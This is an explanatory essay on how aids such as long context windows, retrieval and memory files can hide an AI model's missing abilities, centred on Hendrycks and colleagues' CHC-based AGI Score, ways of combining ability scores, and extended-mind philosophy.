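# Capability contortions: how tools and workarounds can hide what an AI model lacks

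## What a capability contortion is and where the idea comes from

A capability contortion is a workaround in which an AI system's strength in one area makes up for a serious weakness in another, so that a test doesn't reveal the weakness. The term comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues. The paper proposes a way to measure how close a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It argues that contortions make AI systems look more general than they are.

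The easiest example to picture is probably a chat assistant that appears to remember past conversations. Suppose a user spent an hour last week telling an assistant about her mother's diet after an operation. Today she opens a new conversation, asks for a dinner recipe for her mother, and gets one without salt, as if the assistant had remembered. The assistant is built around a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Training ended months ago, and last week's conversation didn't change the weights. Other software saved the transcript and pasted it in front of today's request, so the model processed the whole conversation again just before it answered. Without that text, the model would have had no information about the mother or her operation.

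Engineers do build products along these lines. *From context to dreams* (2026), an engineering post by the software company Red Hat, describes a "prompt assembly" step that gathers the conversation history, material from databases and stored long-term memories into the model's input. All of it has to fit in the context window, the text and other input a model can take into account at one time. The software that builds the prompts, gives the model its tools and manages the context is called the harness, or scaffold. A tool is an outside program that the model can call, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a web search. An aid is anything outside the model's weights that a test may allow or forbid, such as a tool, a memory file or the harness itself.

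A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights alone. The essay *You Exist In The Long Context* contrasts this with the context window, using the example of a role-playing game that a model runs from a book. According to the essay, the game works mainly because context windows have grown so much, and less because training sets have grown.

### The test behind the term

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and depth of mental abilities. To make this measurable, they adopted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory from psychometrics, the science of mental testing.

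CHC theory grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Researchers attribute the results in each group to a shared ability. The theory arranges these abilities in three levels. The version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, has one general factor at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle, and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom, according to the summary in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow designs from CHC theory, openly or not. The theory also has critics, and Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to the debate over its limitations.

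Applying CHC theory to machines was less obvious than it may sound. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers had been arguing about "general intelligence" largely without reference to the literature on human testing, which already defined it. The theory can also be used to build different tests for AI. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but keeps only five broad domains and scores each of them 0, 0.5 or 1.

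Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and broke each into narrower ones. They did this because a system may pass a broad task by compensating with some other ability, so a pass does not reveal which abilities the system has. This reasoning is an early form of the idea of a contortion. They left out bodily abilities such as movement and touch. They also scored the storage of long-term memories separately from their retrieval, whereas McGrew's list of 16 combines the two into a single ability. The separation matters for the results because a model that recalls much of its training data but keeps nothing from yesterday can earn points for retrieval and still get zero for storage.

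Each ability counts for 10%, and the sum is the AGI Score, from 0 to 100%. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on other mental tests quite well. Hendrycks and colleagues did not want to assume this holds for AI, so they weighted all the abilities equally. The table shows the scores they published in October 2025 for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
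|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | None |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving novel problems) | 0% | 7% | Finding a hidden rule; adapting when the rule changes |
| Working memory (holding and manipulating information in active attention) | 2% | 4% | Sounds, most visual items, half of the items that combine senses |
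| Long-term memory storage (keeping new information for later sessions) | 0% | 0% | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling stored knowledge fluently and accurately) | 4% | 4% | All 4 points for avoiding false statements; 2 of 6 for fluency |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Visual reasoning, scanning a scene, parts of perception and image generation |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgment, part of voice |
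| Speed | 3% | 3% | Everything except reading, writing and simple arithmetic |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** | |

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), by Adam Khoja, another of Hendrycks's co-authors, and the writer Laura Hiscott, attributes GPT-5's gains mainly to image support, audio support, a much larger context window and better mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues call a profile with full marks in some rows and zero in another "jagged". They warn against relying on the total, because a system could reach 90% with a zero for memory storage and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limits it. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile.

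The percentages look slightly more precise than they are. The test consists of task descriptions with sample questions, some with benchmark thresholds, and people can grade a system by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could give different scores.

The scores are also old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from the same year, also uses the 2025 figures. In October 2025 Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later, undated note to his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in that forecast, but he gave no new score. The 57% therefore applies only to one model from 2025.

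### Long context for memory, search for recall

The paper gives two examples of contortions, and both concern memory.

One contortion extends the pasted transcript to a larger scale. Practitioners load a very long context window with whatever the system has to keep track of, sometimes an entire codebase, and the model can then work with the material as though it had learned it. Hendrycks and colleagues class the context window as working memory, so on their account a strength in working memory is covering for missing long-term storage. They object that the method is inefficient and needs a lot of computation, that it can overload the mechanisms a model uses to attend to the relevant parts of its input, and that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Khoja and Hiscott write that long contexts give a false impression of long-term memory, since the model starts over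 with every new session.

For real storage, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as new experience comes in. They mention a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that engineers can train while leaving the original ones unchanged.

None of this makes a long context window worthless in their test. GPT-4's small window limited its ability to read long documents, and GPT-5's better handling of long contexts helped it to full marks in reading. A long window can earn credit as reading ability. It cannot earn any as storage. (The items for textual working memory, oddly enough, barely touch the long window. A typical one asks the model to add a number to a list of three and then reverse the list.)

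The other example is search. Language models hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods as if they were facts. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents from a database or the web and places them in the context before the model answers. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this often mitigates the problem, but they argue that it hides two gaps. The first is that the model may be unable to reliably retrieve facts stored in its own parameters. The second, which they consider more critical, is that the model has no memory of its own that grows with private conversations and changing circumstances. Engineers can point RAG at private documents, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept a database lookup as a substitute for a memory that learns.

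They see two risks in mistaking contortions for real breadth. People may misjudge when AGI will arrive, and may also conclude that AI abilities are too jagged to understand systematically, when part of the confusion comes from the workarounds.

These are arguments from the paper's discussion section, and its evidence for them is indirect. GPT-5 scored zero on both storage and avoiding hallucinations in the paper's profile. Hendrycks and colleagues did not compare GPT-5 with and without search, or with long and short contexts, so the paper does not measure how much a contortion hides.

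### What the test allows and forbids

To test long-term memory storage, testers must ask their questions in a new session, separate from the one in which they presented the material, and must disable external tools such as internet search. These rules keep working memory from being mistaken for long-term storage. In the sample items, a tester might introduce several fictional people, teach the model an invented cipher or present a 3,000-word story, then ask questions after "48 hours' worth of experiences", which seems to refer to an amount of intervening material more than to hours on a clock. Other items call for a week's worth. In one of them, the user mentions that she now weighs 160 pounds instead of 155, and after a week's worth of experiences the tester asks for a body-mass calculation to see which weight the model uses.

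The assistant with the pasted transcript clearly violates the purpose of these rules, but it is less clear whether it violates their exact wording. Hendrycks and colleagues name only one tool here, internet search, and do not mention memory files that a harness loads into a new session.

The hallucination items similarly require testers to switch off search. To earn the 4 points, a model must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions that OpenAI compiled. Some of the paper's own sample questions contain a false premise, such as one that asks for the key strategy of Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the SimpleQA questions. They add that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often, which suggests to them that ordinary engineering can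 solve the problem.

The paper's appendices, which set out the rules for each ability, contain few bans on tools, despite the paper's concerns about workarounds.

| Rule on external tools | Items, with their share of the AGI Score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tools disabled | Commonsense (2%), arithmetic (2%), textual working memory (2%), all of long-term memory storage (10%), hallucinations (4%) | 20% |
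| Search enabled | Current affairs (1%) | 1% |
| No rule given | Science, social science, history and popular culture (7%); all of reading and writing (10%); algebra, geometry, probability and calculus (8%); all of on-the-spot reasoning (10%); auditory, visual and cross-modal working memory (8%); retrieval fluency (6%); all of visual processing (10%), auditory processing (10%) and speed (10%) | 79% |

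The exception for current affairs is understandable, because a model's weights cannot contain the result of an election held after its training ended. But it seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper. A few pages earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues call it a contortion to use search to make up for the lack of an updatable memory. They do not explain the exception, and at 1% it hardly affects the total.

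The 79% of items with no rule matter more. Hendrycks and colleagues may have assumed no tools would be used for many of them, and a search engine would be little help anyway with some, such as telling which of two notes is higher. Tools would clearly help with others, since a code interpreter can solve a good deal of algebra and a web search can answer most questions about the Congress of Vienna.

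GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned 6 of the 20 points for which testers had to disable tools, with full marks for commonsense, arithmetic and textual working memory, and zero for storage and hallucinations. The entire rise from 27% to 57% therefore came on items for which the rules did not ban tools. The published rules do not guarantee that GPT-5 scored 57% without tools, but this does not show that tools produced the rise. Much of it came from seeing and hearing, for which GPT-4 had scored nothing.

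The rules also don't forbid a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which the software switches between quick answers and longer reasoning. A model can still lose points for long reasoning on items where time matters. In the speed tests, excessive "thinking" time on a simple task counts toward the time limit. The retrieval fluency items also have a limit, typically 60 seconds, and one of the voice items requires conversation without long delays. Researchers disagree about whether a test of this kind should have excluded chains of thought.

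*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for drawing on a century of test construction and for specifying exactly whom the AI has to match. But it finds that the definition also leaves open whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. A plain prompt is about the least help a model can get, and a harness that writes the prompt, supplies the documents and loads last week's transcript provides much more.

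Researchers take three positions on how a test should treat such help. Some would test the model without its aids, because an aid can hide a missing ability. Others would test the whole system, aids included, because that is what people use. A third group would test both ways and compare the scores to show how much the aids contribute.

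## The case for testing a model without its aids

Suppose a tester wants to know how much history a model has kept from its training, and asks about the Congress of Vienna. If the model can search the web, a correct answer shows that it can search, but the tester can't tell whether it also knows the history. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this point with a similar example in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), even though they generally prefer to test systems with their tools in place.

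Hendrycks and colleagues also distrust scores that rest on workarounds because they hold that a mind's weakest part limits the whole, that workarounds lead people to misjudge how close AGI is, and that workarounds tend to fail under strain. The point about the history question is close to a matter of logic, but these other reasons are mostly claims about how AI systems behave, which have to be tested by measurement.

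### Finding the missing ability

Psychologists have spent decades building tests that each measure one mental ability. People taking a memory test, for example, can't use notes. Burnell and colleagues note that researchers usually restrict tools in this way when testing people, to control the conditions and target a specific mental process. Hendrycks and colleagues built their test from narrow abilities for a similar reason, to guard against what they call "compensatory strategies".

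Testing a model without its aids helps show why it fails. Suppose an assistant can't recall the mother's diet from last week's conversation. Burnell and colleagues would call this a failure of learning if the system never took in the fact, and a failure of memory if it did but later lost it. An engineer would probably repair the two differently. If the harness pastes in the old transcript, the assistant gets the recipe right and the engineer learns nothing about either failure.

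Diagnosis also helps with prediction. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares it to high jumping. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85% of her attempts is not much use without the heights of the bars. If she reliably clears two metres and no more, we can predict that she will fail at three. Similarly, a tester who knows which abilities a system has and which ones a job demands can make a reasonable guess about how it will do at a job nobody has tried it on. Prunty and colleagues would rather deploy a weaker system whose failures are predictable than a stronger one whose failures are not.

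Isolating an ability is harder than the notebook example suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that abilities depend on each other. Following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and answering a question about what another person believes takes reasoning as well as general knowledge. Several of their tests therefore measure abilities in combination.

Prunty and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with existing benchmarks. They began with 18 abilities and had two language models rate how much of each ability about 19,500 benchmark questions required. The models' ratings agreed so poorly for two abilities that the researchers dropped them. Hard questions tend to be hard in several ways at once, so the demands for the other 16 overlapped heavily, and the researchers merged them into eight. Every question required some language ability, and 97% required only a low level of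 it. The result shows that switching off a model's tools isn't enough to isolate the ability being tested, because a model with no search engine can still reach an answer through an ability the tester did not have in mind. A purpose-built test might fare better than these ready-made benchmarks.

Whether separate abilities are worth knowing is an empirical question. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle in complicated interactions with people, but they say researchers have yet to demonstrate such links. Prunty and colleagues profiled six Google and OpenAI models and found similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses. The models did best on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and worst on planning actions and reasoning about objects. Performance varied far more between abilities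 than between models. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to use profiles, but the researchers offer theirs as a way to choose candidates for a trial, not as a replacement for it.

### The weakest part of the engine

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to a high-performance engine, with general intelligence as its horsepower. They say that the weakest components limit the power, however good the others are, and that several components of current AI are "highly defective". If they are right, a workaround is particularly harmful when it covers the weakest component, because it hides what limits the system. A developer who relies on the aided score may keep improving parts that already work.

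The comparison is plausible for some tasks and wrong for others. Prunty and colleagues call a task compensatory if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and bottlenecked if the weakest required ability limits performance. A person who forgets to do things at the right time can make up for it with careful planning. But a person with no memory for the learned movements of driving can't drive, even with excellent spatial reasoning. A model with no lasting memory may be at no disadvantage on a proof it can finish in one session, but it may be very bad at a job that depends on what a client said last month.

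Hendrycks and colleagues' scores also count against a strict reading of the engine analogy. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero for memory storage. If the weakest part set the limit for everything, GPT-5 would have been no improvement on GPT-4, and nobody believes that. Burnell and colleagues have a more cautious hypothesis, which seems much easier to defend. They suggest that a system with a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

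There is little direct evidence on how often a model's weakest ability limits its performance on real tasks. To infer abilities from test results, Prunty and colleagues had to assume a rule for how a question's several demands combine. They tried five settings, from a plain average to something close to a weakest-link rule, on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they already knew. Under the plain average, the correlation between true and estimated ability was as low as 0.61 for one ability. Under the intermediate setting they adopted, it was at least 0.76 for all eight. But at each setting they used the same rule to generate the simulated answers and to analyse them, so the exercise shows which rule makes abilities easier to recover but can't show which rule real tasks follow. The researchers leave that question to future work.

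### Putting a date on AGI

To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster has to judge what is still missing. Suppose two forecasters try the assistant with the saved transcript. One thinks memory is a solved problem, while the other knows about the transcript and thinks the work has barely begun. They will give different dates for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against the first forecaster's kind of mistake, though they don't give an example of a forecaster who made it.

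A lot can depend on whether a model is tested without its aids. Khoja, for example, forecasts an even chance of a 95% AGI Score by the end of 2028. A system with that score must earn at least 5 of the 10 points for memory storage, where GPT-5 earned none. His forecast therefore includes a bet that some company will reach that minimum, presumably without using a pasted transcript.

People can also recognize the gap and still expect it to close soon. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of it. Hendrycks and colleagues, writing at the same time, thought that barriers such as hallucinations and continual learning made a score of 100% unlikely within a year.

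Part of the forecasting argument is true by definition. If AGI means a high score on a test that forbids a workaround, then anyone who counts the workaround will get the date of AGI wrong, but they won't necessarily get the date of anything else wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer their score as a direct predictor of automation or economic effects, and a company that wants an assistant to remember its customers may be happy with saved transcripts. The missing memory matters to that company only if the transcripts stop being good enough.

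### When the workaround fails

Hendrycks and colleagues call the impression of generality that workarounds create "brittle". Their main example is a long context that can't keep up with weeks of accumulated work. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a system relying on contortions does well in controlled tests but collapses when one piece of scaffolding breaks, the context resets or conditions drift. Performance drops all at once, and users don't know why something that worked yesterday doesn't work today.

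This could happen to the assistant. The company might move its database, so that last week's transcripts fail to load and the model confidently recommends a salty soup. Or the conversations might grow too long for the context window, and the harness might replace them with a summary that omits the line about salt. A test run a month earlier with the transcript in place would not have revealed the risk of either failure.

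The argument that aids make a system brittle depends more on measurement than the other arguments for removing them. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report how often workarounds fail in use, and *From Checklists to Clusters* likewise describes a pattern of failure without giving a rate. Hendrycks and colleagues' complaint about long contexts also concerns the technology of 2025, and better context handling could weaken it without affecting the rest of their case. Workarounds are also not the only source of trouble, since Prunty and colleagues report that AI systems in general often shift or collapse unpredictably once companies deploy them. To show that aids make a system more brittle, a researcher would have to compare its failures with and without them.

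Even when a workaround is reliable, there is some reason to test the model without it. Prunty and colleagues worry about tasks that turn out to need a "hidden" ability, one that people take for granted in any adult but that the system lacks. An operator who knows that an assistant relies on transcripts because it has no memory of its own can plan for times when the transcripts are missing.

### How an average covers a zero

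After removing the aids, testers must still decide how to combine the results. Suppose they have ten scores, each for a single ability tested without outside help. If they take an ordinary average, a high score in mathematics makes up for a zero in memory, so the average can hide a missing ability just as the aids can.

A scoring rule is compensatory if a high score on one item can offset a low score on another, and non-compensatory if it can't. A school that admits students on their average mark uses a compensatory rule, while a school that requires a pass in every subject uses a non-compensatory one. The AGI Score is compensatory, which doesn't fit the engine analogy well, because the working parts of an engine can't usually make up for one that has failed.

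There is a whole family of averages between these two rules, and one formula, the generalised mean, covers them all:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

The x_i are the n scores, and p controls how far high scores can make up for low ones. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores' product. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

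GPT-5's ability scores, each out of 100 and in the order of the table in the previous section, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57, and their geometric mean is 0 because one score is 0. The table below shows what happens if memory storage improves and everything else stays the same.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) |
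|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 57.1 | 38.6 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 58.0 | 48.5 | 37.0 |
| 30 | 60.0 | 54.2 | 49.1 |

The arithmetic mean barely changes when a model overcomes a failure in storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant bottleneck, but the geometric mean changes far too much. Raising the storage score from 0 to 1, which no user would notice, lifts the geometric mean by more than 38 points, and the next 29 points of real progress add fewer than 16. While storage stays at 0, the geometric mean does too, even if GPT-5's speed score rises from 30 to 100.

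This instability matters in practice because Hendrycks and colleagues published their scores in whole percentage points of the total, and one such point is 10 on the scale used here. If one grader gave GPT-5 one point for storage and another gave it none, its geometric mean would be 48.5 under the first grader and 0 under the second.

The right value of p depends on the purpose. Prunty and colleagues use a weighted version of the same formula to match AI systems to jobs, with p expressing an assumption about the work. A low p suits an activity that needs competence in every important ability, and a high p suits one in which a strength can make up for a weakness. Their default is the geometric mean, which would be zero if any ability were zero, but they estimate abilities on a scale that never reaches zero.

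### Fourati's coherence measure

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses a range of values for p rather than a single one. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and that the arithmetic mean instead rewards specialists.

He starts with the ten scores and replaces any zero with 0.000001 so that the formula does not break down. He then computes the generalised mean for values of p from −1 to 1 and plots the results as a curve. A system with equal scores gets a flat line, and one with uneven scores gets a curve that drops towards the strict end of the range, p = −1. Finally, he divides the area under the curve by 2, the width of the range, to get the final figure, which is the curve's average height.

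| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58, which Hendrycks and colleagues have since revised to 57. His measure places GPT-5 less than a quarter of the way to AGI, while the AGI Score places it more than halfway. But its relative lead over GPT-4 is larger on his measure, at more than triple GPT-4's score compared with about double on the AGI Score.

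GPT-5 has a zero in its profile, so its geometric mean should be 0. The 16 in the middle of the table comes entirely from replacing that zero with a tiny number, and it depends on how tiny the number is. Making the replacement on the 0-to-100 scale, as in Fourati's main formula, gives about 10. Converting the scores to fractions of 1 first gives his 16. The area is less sensitive to this choice. For the current profile, it is about 23 with the replacement made on fractions and about 22 with a true zero.

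But the area still rises sharply when the zero is replaced by a higher score. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for memory storage and improves in nothing else. The arithmetic mean goes from 57 to 60, and the area from about 23 to about 54. He takes this to suggest that modest progress in the weakest ability can bring disproportionate gains in coherence. However, the gain follows from the formula, which already rests on the assumption that a near-zero score should pull down the overall result. Only a test of such a system could show whether a GPT-5 with a poor memory would be twice as useful as a GPT-5 with none.

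Fourati looks for support in other benchmarks. GPT-5's 24 is closer than 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7 is close to its 6% on a hard collection of reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the puzzles are, so a match with one benchmark may be luck. Fourati also lists a much higher score, 88%, for the slightly later GPT-5.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

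The measure also depends on how finely a test divides each ability. When Fourati recalculated the ability scores themselves with geometric means, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70 to 19. It fell because GPT-5 scored zero on adapting to a changed rule, which is worth a single point of the AGI Score. (The 19 again depends on the tiny number used in place of zero. With a true zero, the score would be 0.) Splitting reasoning into twenty parts would create more chances for a zero, which would make GPT-5 look worse even though the model hadn't changed.

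A stricter average can penalise only the weaknesses that appear in the scores. If testers leave search on and a model stops stating falsehoods, its hallucination score goes up, and so does its average under every version of the formula. Fourati's other example applies the measure to 17 benchmarks from Google's report on its model Gemini 3 Pro, which mix a mathematics contest taken without tools with tests of coding and tool use by AI agents. Gemini 3 Pro got 67, not far below its ordinary average of about 72. The small gap means that its results were fairly even across the benchmarks, but it doesn't show which of them depended on aids.

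Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, which is to publish the whole profile, because even a total of 90% could hide a zero for memory. A profile doesn't require anyone to choose p, and a reader can see the zero at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a philosophical reason for the same practice. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar from people, and they reject models that place all intelligence on a single scale. However, a profile doesn't produce a ranking, and people will probably still want one. Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence, and recommends that developers report the ordinary average alongside his measure.

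### People compensate too

An obvious objection to testing a model without its aids is that people also use their strengths to cover their weaknesses. According to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), competent adults do this routinely, like the student who procrastinates, gets a D on the midterm and then works twice as hard. *From Checklists to Clusters* criticizes contortions severely, but it still counts notebooks, calculators and search engines as real extensions of what a person can do. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, it seems unfair to forbid a machine what that adult does every day. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a true AGI might consist of several separable parts and fail the test for that reason.

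Part of the answer comes from CHC research, which finds that people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. A person who scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories would be extraordinary. People who compensate are usually making up for a moderate weakness with other abilities that all work to some degree. The student with the D, for example, can still form memories. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers rely on this pattern without thinking about it. They compare candidates on experience and special skills because they can assume that every adult has the basics, which they can't assume of an AI system.

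Fourati cites further research suggesting that compensation has limits in people too. He draws on a 2000 paper on children by Fry and Hale for the finding that weak working memory or slow processing can hold back reasoning and learning. He also cites Raymond Cattell, one of the psychologists CHC theory is named after, for the view that extreme imbalance between abilities goes with impairment rather than high general intelligence.

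This evidence supports less than Fourati claims. He reads the positive manifold as a sign that abilities reinforce one another, but abilities would also correlate across people if a common cause raised them all, and CHC theory itself puts a general factor at the top. Neither explanation rules out a strong ability making up for a weak one in a particular person. The correlations also come from tests of people, and may not apply to machines. GPT-5 combines full marks in mathematics with a zero for memory storage, which would be a very unusual profile in a person, so human correlations alone can't prove that a model with no memory must be impaired overall.

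The objection is also aimed at a stronger claim than unaided testing needs. Psychologists know that people use notebooks, but they take the notebook away during a memory test because they want to measure memory. They don't conclude that the person will be helpless at home. Fairness does require testing the model and people under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues ask that people in the comparison group get whatever tools the AI system gets, so a tester can allow a search engine or ban it, as long as the same rule applies to both.

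## The case for testing the whole system

Giving people and machines the same tools makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't settle which tools belong in the test. Some people would allow them all because any tool a tester removes may be part of the mind being tested. Others want to know what the system will do once people start using it, and don't much care where the mind ends.

### A mind made of separable parts

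The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* borrows an example from the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which features wolf-like animals called tines. A single tine is about as intelligent as a wolf, but a pack of four or five exchanges thoughts through high-pitched sound and becomes one person, as intelligent as a human. The post imagines an AI with four parts that are likewise stupid alone but together think much as people do. Testers who switched off some of the parts would conclude that the system had no general intelligence.

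The post argues that an AGI should resemble people in what it can think, regardless of how it thinks. It objects that Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a mind is a single unit located in one place, so their test measures how closely an AI fits human ideas about minds. It also raises the question of whether they mean that some AGIs would score 100% or that all would. A low score rules out AGI only if all would, and the artificial pack is meant as a counterexample to that claim, though the post concedes that such systems may be rare.

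The example proves less than the post claims. Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools on some items, but they don't tell testers to take a system apart. An artificial pack could take the whole test with its four parts running, and a model could take it with the trainable memory module that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

The post's more convincing objection is that the paper gives no rule for deciding what testers may disable. One of its examples is the question of why a chain of thought doesn't count as a workaround. Removing the assistant's saved transcripts damages the system if they are like a member of the pack, but only takes away equipment if they are like a notebook. Philosophers have argued for decades about where to draw this line for people.

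### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that a person's mind can include things outside the body. One example is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can rotate a shape on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about a second. They often rotate it on the screen just to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They expect readers to accept the implant's rotation as part of the player's thinking. The computer performs the same rotation, so they see no good reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the skull.

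Under the parity principle in philosophy, something in the outside world is part of the thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it were done in the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to beliefs with the story of Otto and Inga. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Everyone would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They also imagine a twin of Otto with an identical brain who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin goes to 51st Street, although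 the two men differ only in what their notebooks contain.

Otto could lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep, and may not be able to when she is drunk, yet nobody says her beliefs disappear. They require only that the information is usually available when needed. By this standard, an assistant whose saved transcripts occasionally fail to load still has a memory, but one whose transcripts are often missing may not. How often a workaround fails therefore matters to both sides of the argument.

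### Search tools, memory files and code

Clark and Chalmers count only some of what a person looks up as part of the mind. They list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case. He rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and it is there because he consciously accepted it earlier. They are less certain that the last feature is necessary.

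They wrote about people, so applying these conditions to an AI system takes some interpretation. The table gives one reading, for three common aids.

| Condition | Web search | Memory file | Code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system rarely acts without it when it is relevant | Often not, since models answer many questions from their weights | Yes, if the harness loads the file into every session | Varies, since a model may attempt a sum without it |
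| The system has easy access to it | Partly, since the model has to find the right page | Yes, while the file fits in the context window | Yes, in products that include one |
| The system trusts it automatically | It shouldn't, since web pages can be wrong | Usually | Usually, although the model's code may contain mistakes |
| The system accepted the information earlier and stored it for that reason | No, since other people wrote the pages | Yes, if the model chose to write the note; doubtful for a raw transcript | Does not apply, since the interpreter is not a store of beliefs |

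Web search meets the conditions least well. Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of them for most people, though certain files on a person's computer might pass. Someone can therefore accept the idea of the extended mind and still agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that looking up the Congress of Vienna is different from knowing about it.

The case for counting the memory file as memory is much stronger. If the assistant writes "her mother must avoid salt" in a file, and the harness loads that file into every later session, the file is close to Otto's notebook. It is arguably more dependable, because Otto has to remember to look. Here the thesis conflicts directly with the storage test, which is meant to stop pasted text from being mistaken for memory.

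The table's conditions fit a code interpreter badly because they are about beliefs, and an interpreter mainly processes information. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates Clark and Chalmers's argument into a part about processing outside the brain and a part about beliefs outside the brain, such as Otto's. Her example of outside processing is a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses. A code interpreter is more like the calculator, so the parity principle is the better guide. If a model multiplied two long numbers using only its weights, everyone would credit it with arithmetic. The principle suggests giving it the same credit for multiplying them with code, at least if the interpreter is reliably available. The case is weaker for an interpreter that a tester attaches for one afternoon, because it is less clearly part of the system's basic equipment.

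### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. They answer on Clark's behalf that it was coupled to a mathematician. The joke illustrates what they call the "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of assuming that something closely connected to a thinker is therefore part of the thinker. The nerve cells that drive a muscle, for example, aren't part of the muscle. They add that a person could carry a rock everywhere and trust it completely, and it still wouldn't be part of that person's memory.

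Adams and Aizawa say philosophers need a theory of what makes a process mental before they can decide what belongs to a mind. On their theory, mental processes must involve representations that, unlike the words in Otto's notebook, don't get their meaning from social convention. The theory also holds that mental processes work by causal principles of their own, which, on present evidence, are found in brains and not in notebooks or DVD players. Adams and Aizawa accept that new evidence could prove them wrong.

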